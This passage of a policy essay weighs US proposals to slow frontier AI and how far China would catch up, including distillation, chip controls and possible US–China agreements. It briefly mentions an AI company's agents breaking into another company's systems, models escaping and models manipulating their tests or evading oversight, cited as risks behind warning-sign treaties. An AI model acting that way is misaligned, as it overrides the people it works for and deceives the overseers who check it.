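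The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further. Its pause covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The threshold has the same problem as PauseAI's. A critic quoted by HotAir puts today's frontier models at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so the pause would also cover models trained with about a hundredth as many.

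Members of Congress have argued at least as much about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November, Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a revision that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

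Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states largely free to go further. If Congress passed a weak waiting period, or none, California could still try to impose a longer one on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have their headquarters there. Companies would prefer a single national standard, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warns that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That argument is stronger for rules on ordinary AI products than for rules on the few companies that train frontier models.

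### A president who doesn't want to slow down

President Trump opposes pacing and binding AI regulation, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, and he has played down broader fears about AI. His administration has opposed even modest state rules. In February it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports, which died in the state Senate. The bill's author was a fellow Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

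The administration does intervene to some extent. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues write that licensing releases under the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump evidently accepts some control over which models reach the public, but he objects to slowing their development, which Amodei's last two principles would do.

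The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November cannot easily overrule him. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation, which he welcomes. Wiblin fears that a bill weakened enough to become law might not be worth much.

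Public opinion could change that. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But these respondents may not have heard the argument about China, and few would choose a senator on this issue alone.

Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already like. Congress could, for example, bar companies from training more powerful models until they have protected their existing ones from Chinese theft. This is a pause with an exit condition, but supporters could present it as a way to beat China. It might be the easiest real limit on training to pass, and it would meet a requirement that Amodei's fifth principle would probably include anyway.

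Legislation may still take a long time. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. At a Washington panel on 1 December, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### How China held back its own chatbots

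China has shown that a government can delay its own AI companies while they are trying to catch up with foreign ones. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but at first only invited users could try it. Rules that came into force on 15 August required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering such services to the public. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months after presenting it, once regulators had approved it and several competitors.

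The Chinese government accepted a commercial cost to its companies even though they were behind. This is evidence that a government in a race will sometimes hold its own side back. But China's motive was largely political control, since the rules also required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The rules did not cover models that companies developed but did not offer to the Chinese public, so Baidu could keep training while it waited. The closest American equivalent is a licence for releases, as in the MONITOR Act. A waiting period or a limit on training would require a sacrifice that China did not make in 2023.

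### Capture, power and lost benefits

David Sacks sees Amodei's plan as regulatory capture and thinks federal testing would slow American companies "horribly". In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. HotAir accuses Anthropic and its associates of having built or funded the only organisations able to do the auditing.

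Auditors' conflicts of interest are a serious problem. Auditors who depend on AI companies for money or future jobs have a reason to be lenient, and those close to one company might be harsher on its rivals. Legislators in Utah are already discussing what to do about companies that choose and pay their own auditors. Congress could have the government choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, or employ them itself, which Amodei's third principle allows.

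Whether the rules would shut out small competitors depends on whom they cover. The critic quoted by HotAir complains that Anthropic's draft sets the frontier at only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But the framework behind the draft covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, and a start-up would fall well below both thresholds. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every rule. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be more likely to ask for immunity in return.

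Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An administration could block models from companies that had annoyed it and spare those from companies that had pleased it. Anthropic's draft reduces this danger by requiring a judge's approval, but a court may be too slow when a model is already escaping. Congress could let the agency stop a model immediately for a few days and require a judge to approve any longer stop.

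The objection is stronger for larger restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) argues that a ban would mean comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Enforcing a permanent ban would probably require much closer supervision of computing than enforcing a waiting period, which applies to a few companies that the government can already name. Supporters of a ban have to believe that the danger justifies this supervision.

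The principles also differ in how much benefit the public would lose. Mandatory testing could keep a useful model from the public while it waits to be tested, as Sacks fears. The waiting period need not delay any release, because it only restricts how the developer uses the model in its own research. Patients and businesses could use the new model as soon as it was ready, but they would wait longer for its successors. If Gould and Bostock are right, these delays would total about four months before superintelligence. Sacks also predicts that China would win if the United States adopted such rules, and a four-month delay would matter much more if Chinese companies were only four months behind.

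## Would China catch up if the United States slowed down alone?

A four-month delay would use up a third of a 12-month American lead over China, but most of a five-month one. President Trump objects that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

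Amodei accepts part of this objection, which is one reason he wants a wider lead. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe. The lead today is much shorter than two years.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of China's lag measure how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more if the United States slows down alone, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on China's future supply of chips and researchers.

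On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but this second comparison groups models by how developers release them, not by country.

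The UK's AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, leading Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested a wider range of skills, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, although an independent index showed the gap holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

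In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American AI. ChinaTalk suspects that the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

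The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If capabilities grow with computing power as they have in the past, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models. It had little evidence to calibrate this estimate, which could be well off.

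### How a follower learns from the leader

Fast-following is the progress a trailing developer makes by learning from the leader's models, methods and publications. Its best-documented form is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

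Distillation saves the follower a lot of computing power. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a company that copies the solutions their models find can skip much of the trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

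A follower can also get the same training for less money, because the newest datasets and training tasks often sell for far less a few months later, according to ChinaTalk. Other knowledge spreads through gossip, hiring and published research. For example, Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Hiring seems to help China less than people often assume. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Theft is the most direct channel, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished model.

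If the United States slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying could at best keep narrowing the gap.

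China can make progress alone, which the comparison to a towed skier may obscure. It has chips and researchers at companies such as DeepSeek, and its laboratories have made important discoveries of their own, especially in efficiency. An American slowdown would probably slow China by less than it slowed the United States.

### Limiting computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk's first scenario limits either the computing power companies use to develop AI or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose some of its lead, but not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

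The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough calculation. A 16-to-1 advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. The last column assumes that fast-following always halves the lead, as it does now.

| American computing power given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without fast-following | Lead with fast-following |
|---|---|---|---|
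| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | About 5 months |
| Three quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | About 3 months |

After the cut, the lead settles at its new level as long as computing power grows at the same rate in both countries. A fixed ceiling on American computing power would be much riskier, because the United States would lose another doubling of its advantage every time China doubled its supply. Four Chinese doublings would eliminate the advantage.

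China could also pool its chips in a single project. The AI Futures Project described a scenario in which such a project used 10% of the world's AI computing power and the leading American project used 15–20%. The American advantage in computing power would then be at most two to one, worth about three months by the same arithmetic, before accounting for any fast-following by China.

The effect of American limits on automated research depends on whether China automates too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If they gave up this advantage and China didn't have it either, the gap would stop widening. But if Chinese developers automated their research while American companies slowed to half speed, China would close a lead of six and a half months in 13 months.

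### Holding new models for six months

In the second scenario, American companies keep training at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk includes this scenario, even though it is not pacing, because American regulation seems to be heading that way.

Suppose a six-month hold begins in January 2027, that American companies previously released models as soon as they finished them, and that Chinese models are seven months behind. A year later, the best unreleased American model is at the January 2028 level and the best one on sale is at the July 2027 level. China's position depends on how much it needs new American models:

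| In January 2028 | China does not need new American models | China loses six months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | June 2027 level | December 2026 level |
| Gap to the best American model on sale | 1 month | 7 months |
| Gap to the best unreleased American model | 7 months | 13 months |

If China relies heavily on American releases, the gap between the Chinese and American models on sale stays the same, and China falls further behind the unreleased American models. If it doesn't, Chinese models nearly match the American models on sale, but the unreleased American models keep the same lead.

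A hold would hurt the United States if a few assumptions changed. Spies could steal an unreleased model, and a hold would give them six more months to do so before its release. American companies would also lose sales, which could leave them with less money for chips. ChinaTalk's author expects them to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. If American companies had already stopped distillation, holding models back would deprive China of much less, so the result would be closer to the middle column.

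### Could the United States win the lead back?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI are less optimistic about a unilateral pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

That estimate is close to the backward-looking gap, so it is about right if Chinese developers cover the same ground as quickly as the Americans did. They might take longer with no new American models to learn from. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a Chinese laboratory that relied entirely on its own computing power would need about 13 months. But existing American models would still be on sale during a pause, so Chinese developers could keep copying them until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have to make their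 own advances to overtake the Americans.

MIRI and ChinaTalk's author disagree less than their conclusions suggest. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and a US lead of six or 13 months is far too short for that. ChinaTalk's author thinks the United States could regulate without an agreement with China, but is considering measures that would delay US AI development by months.

If AI progress continues roughly as it has, it seems the United States could regain a lead it gave up by slowing down, despite the stronger objection that the loss would be permanent. The American lead comes largely from having more chips, which the country would keep during a pause. Once the companies resumed, that advantage would tend to produce the same lead again. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to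 two years, and argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is too small to matter.

The objection is much stronger if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because by Rodriguez's reasoning a pause could then set American companies back by much more time than the pause itself lasted. China could also gain a military advantage that more chips would not undo. Anyone who expects such rapid self-improvement should want any slowdown by the United States alone to end well before China catches up.

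### Protecting the lead with chip controls and security

Export controls are meant to make a US slowdown safer by slowing China too, but they also add to the friction between the two governments. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented the same chips in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

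ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. For every 10% of that rented supply the rule stops, China's computing power for frontier training would fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore gain the United States more than five months in computing power, though perhaps less in capability, since China could still copy American models.

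The Chinese AI company Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app, and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

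Over a longer period, the controls could push China towards its own chips, as an analyst argues in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Those chips are not yet a full replacement. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT, for example, can use only a fifth of the advanced memory it produces. Controls therefore protect a slowdown of a year or two better than one of ten years.

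Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects restrictions on distillation to work sooner than limits on computing power. He told VOA that the restrictions affect updates to existing models, while the limits affect the large training runs behind new ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect organised copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Copiers can still see much of what a model does when it writes code.

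Blocking distillation lengthens the American lead but also makes China less dependent on American progress. If the United States counts on a 13-month lead over a China that no longer copies its models, it cannot also count on its own slowdown to slow China, because that effect depends on copying.

Companies also have to protect their model weights, because a single theft could eliminate the U.S. lead. A pause makes this more urgent, since a stolen model would remain the best in the world for as long as the pause lasted. Chip controls also help a little, because China would still need a lot of computing power to run a stolen model for many users.

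### How long could one country afford to slow down?

This table shows how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. Unless otherwise stated, the United States starts with a lead of six and a half months.

| Assumption | American development stops | American development runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its present speed | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| China slows by half as much as the United States | 13 months | 26 months |
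| Controls first widen the lead to 13 months, then China keeps its present speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| AI triples the speed of Chinese research | About 2 months | Less than 3 months |
| China steals the best American model | No time | No time |

If China keeps its present speed, the United States could lose the four months that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period and still be ahead. It could take the extra year that Amodei hopes for and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or controls first widened the lead. A two-year delay would be longer than the lead under any of these assumptions.

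In these figures, the United States uses up its whole lead. If it kept a three-month lead instead, the full stop in the first row could last only three and a half months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government can keep postponing a slowdown on the grounds that it isn't far enough ahead.

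## What could the United States and China agree on?

A slowdown that outlasts the American lead needs China's cooperation. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but that doesn't slow either of them. The table lists that step and four more ambitious ones in order of difficulty. The middle three come from Amodei's September essay.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What the other side must check | Who supports it |
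|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Some secrecy about its own accidents | Very little | Both governments |
| Ban on a few dangerous uses | Weapons and tactics it mostly says it doesn't want | Military systems and laboratories, which are easy to hide | Both governments on nuclear launches; Amodei on biological weapons |
| Testing before release | Some time, and some knowledge of its models' weaknesses | Whether developers ran the tests honestly | Amodei; the US Treasury Secretary wants to exchange methods |
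| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Part of the benefit of its newest models | How companies use unreleased models in their own research | Amodei |
| Halt | All further frontier progress | Chips, data centres and research | MIRI and PauseAI |

### The hotline

If an AI agent attacks a country's power grid, the government may not be able to tell whether a foreign military ordered the attack or a foreign company lost control of its software. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would have assured Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese system in July instead of Hugging Face's. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also warns that governments could mistake such incidents for intentional escalation.

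The hotline came out of summits between the two presidents in 2026. Trump visited China in May, and they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's list of the results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh of eight.

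The two governments published separate accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to occur "by November 2026". China's account calls it an "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name matters little, but a dispute over the meaning of "incident" would matter more.

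Neither account defines the word. One investor pointed out to AFP that it could cover a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a market crash. People on China's negotiating side hoped to agree in November on which events a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

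The United States and the Soviet Union took years over the same questions. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

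A government can report only what its companies tell it. New York's RAISE Act will give developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. That may be quick enough for a regulator, but it is very slow if the other country thinks it is under attack.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November. More is known about the plans for the meeting than its results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi had already met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according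 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Banning a few uses

Bessent reported one new agreement from Shenzhen, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this. In the Chinese account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

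Both versions leave a lot of room for interpretation. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

An earlier agreement, from November 2024, was narrower and better. The two countries agreed that only humans would hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The agreement specifies who must decide, and each government gives up almost nothing by accepting it, because neither wants to hand that decision to a machine. Neither can inspect the other's launch systems, so the promise depends on self-interest. Going further would be harder, and another text from Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.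 It recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept.

The easiest agreement Amodei proposes concerns biological weapons. Both countries have already renounced these under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the convention is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades while a member.

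With AI, the greater worry may be individuals who could do what once took a state laboratory. The two governments would then have to promise to stop their own companies' models from helping such people. China would probably give up more, because many of its best models are open-weight and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep open-source policy out of the talks. That would make the talks easier, but they would not cover one of the main ways a dangerous model could spread.

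### Testing before release

Rules in several countries already require or encourage developers to test for the same few grave dangers before releasing a model, according to GCSP. China has required companies to pass a security assessment since 2023, although largely for political reasons. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before release.

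Such an agreement could be more or less demanding. At a minimum, the two governments could tell each other how they test. They could also promise that every frontier developer will run certain tests, or let outsiders confirm the results, perhaps through the global standards body that Amodei suggests, as the Los Angeles Times reports. Bessent has offered the minimum. MacCarthy and Schonander would also go no further than exchanging technical practices, without a negotiated deal.

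Even exchanging test methods carries a risk, because a realistic test of whether a model can bring down a power grid has to include a good deal of information about how to do it. GCSP expects some tests to remain classified for this reason. The two governments could share the general method and keep the questions secret, but then neither could tell whether the other's questions were any good.

They would also need to send the right people. In both countries, the experts who know how to test frontier models often lack political authority, while the officials with authority lack the expertise, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations that include both, and point to a 2024 Geneva meeting that stalled. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could build some trust with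 China while the federal government moves slowly. California has most of the AI companies but can't conclude a treaty.

Shared testing would make some releases safer without slowing development much. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted the November talks to address the risk of losing control of frontier models. That risk begins before release, so testing alone won't cover it.

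### A speed limit

The next level would restrict how quickly AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make it much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists drew up a list of red lines for AI. One rules out systems that can autonomously replicate or improve themselves, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. That goes further than Amodei's limit, which would slow such systems down.

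Whether a limit is fair to China depends on its form. Suppose China is six and a half months behind and both countries slow to half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but the American lead in time doubles to 13 months. If both countries instead accept a ceiling that no model may exceed, American companies reach it first and have to wait there, and Chinese companies catch up some months later.

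The United States would therefore prefer a limit on how fast AI advances, while China would prefer a cap on how capable it can become. Amodei has chosen the limit on speed, which favours the country in the lead. He could defend this choice by saying that no American president would sign a cap, which is probably true.

It would be hard to persuade President Trump to accept even his version. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the APEC summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A speed limit would also be much harder to check than a release test, because it governs what companies do with unreleased models inside their own data centres.

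### Agreeing when to brake

There may be no need to negotiate a speed. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on what would make them slow down. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Her plan works roughly like this:

1. The governments name the outcomes that neither wants, such as AI that copies itself, speeds up the development of its own successors, escapes oversight or enables a catastrophic biological or cyber attack. They leave out censorship, surveillance and military use, on which they won't agree.
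2. They choose warning signs that appear before those outcomes. AI might be doing a fast-growing share of AI research, for example, or models might be getting better at manipulating their tests. A company's use of computing power might jump.
3. When the signs show that danger is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, developers slow or pause certain kinds of work that the governments specified beforehand.
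4. Each side makes cheating by the other easy enough to detect, and expensive enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect. Imperfect checks can still deter cheating, and in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, they do so if they catch more than a third of it. If getting caught also carries a penalty of 3, a caught cheat's payoff falls from 2 to −1. Cheating is then worth 5 − 6*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of detection. This is less than the 4 from honest restraint when *q* exceeds one sixth, so a heavier penalty can make up for weaker checks.

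The difficulty is finding someone who could impose the penalty. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become warier of dealing with them. Governments that don't trust one another comply because being listed is expensive. But listing works best on countries that depend on foreign banks more than those banks depend on them. No third party has that kind of leverage over the United States or China, though the two have it over each other.

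Each country could threaten to punish cheating with tariffs or by cutting off chips or minerals. But they already use these measures in other disputes, and the United States can't deter cheating by threatening to withhold chips it already withholds. It would have to relax some controls first, or find another penalty.

Some warning signs would also be hard for a foreign government to detect. It might notice a surge in computing power, but only the company knows how much of its research AI is doing. The leading country's models will tend to show the signs first, so if the brake applied only to the company concerned, the leader would keep stopping while the follower caught up. The brake would have to apply to both countries. Chinese developers would then have to stop because of something an American model did, and Beijing would want to see the evidence.

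Wagman's plan still seems more promising than a permanent speed limit, because a government that doubts the danger could accept it, just as it could accept the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

### A halt, and who would run it

Under a halt, both countries would give up the chance to build superintelligence first, along with the medicines, products and military advantages that better models might bring. In exchange, neither would have to fear that the other was about to build it. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that without a deal, even countries whose AI stayed under control might sabotage each other's projects for fear of being dominated, and that this could lead to war.

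Few observers expect a halt soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that he considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute says even a slowdown would need coordination that is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

If the politics changed enough to allow a deal, MIRI's draft agreement would have the United States and China decide the main questions together in an Executive Council, with a technical body to do the monitoring. Other countries could join without getting an equal say.

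MIRI keeps the number of deciding parties small partly because the rules would need frequent changes. A limit on training runs that was safe in January might be too loose by June if somebody found a more efficient way to train. If every member had to approve a tighter limit, and each had an independent 90% chance of approving it promptly, the chance that all of them would do so would be 81% with two members, about 35% with ten and about 12% with 20. A small council also has fewer people who could leak what inspectors find. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so no agreement would work without both.

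A council with two members has no tie-breaker. If each could block any change, either government could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to tighten it. The council could avoid this by making the stricter option the default, with limits tightening on a schedule unless both governments vote to keep them.

### What Beijing wants

Such a council would be in tension with China's official position. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and a system that is "fair and reasonable", as its foreign ministry put it on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The ministry also said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI. People on the negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian that the talks should let more countries be heard.

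The two governments have also wanted different things from the talks. In earlier official talks, China treated AI much like climate change, as a technical subject that could help stabilise the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. Running the new dialogue through the trade negotiations is closer to the Chinese approach. It gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the dialogue.

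Some Chinese specialists see room for more agreement. An article published by Tsinghua CISS describes the two countries as beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. The harder task, according to a column carried by Jewish World Review, is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back".

They have grounds for suspicion. Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead before it negotiates the harder limits. Bessent praised the military agreement but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

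The suspicion may be partly right, but that wouldn't make the danger less real. An American official could sincerely fear losing control of AI and also want to beat China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the same column, expects self-interest to decide what each country does about safety, so a deal would have to serve Chinese interests as Beijing sees them.

Chip export controls need not rule out an agreement. Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, including the years in which Washington and Moscow signed their main arms treaties. But the Soviet Union could build missiles without American parts, while Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips. Beijing therefore sees the controls as already slowing AI development in China but not in the United States.

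MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, which is sensible for talks about a hotline or an exchange of test methods. But that exclusion probably couldn't last if the talks turned to slowing or halting AI development, because China would be likely to ask for chips in return. Every chip China received would make it easier for it to catch up if the agreement collapsed. Offering chips might also persuade China less than it once would have, since Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy.

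### What Washington and Moscow managed

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, but they still slowly limited their most dangerous weapons.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | What it did | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years and limited missile defences to two sites each | Satellites and other methods that needed no access |
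| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and at one missile plant in each country |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | Limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules | Twelve kinds of inspection and regular exchanges of data |

The first agreements to limit US and Soviet nuclear missiles froze what satellites could count, so neither side had to let in inspectors. Missile silos are large and don't move, and submarines have to be built in shipyards. But SALT I didn't limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs could fail in a similar way, as developers put more effort into better algorithms and later stages of training.

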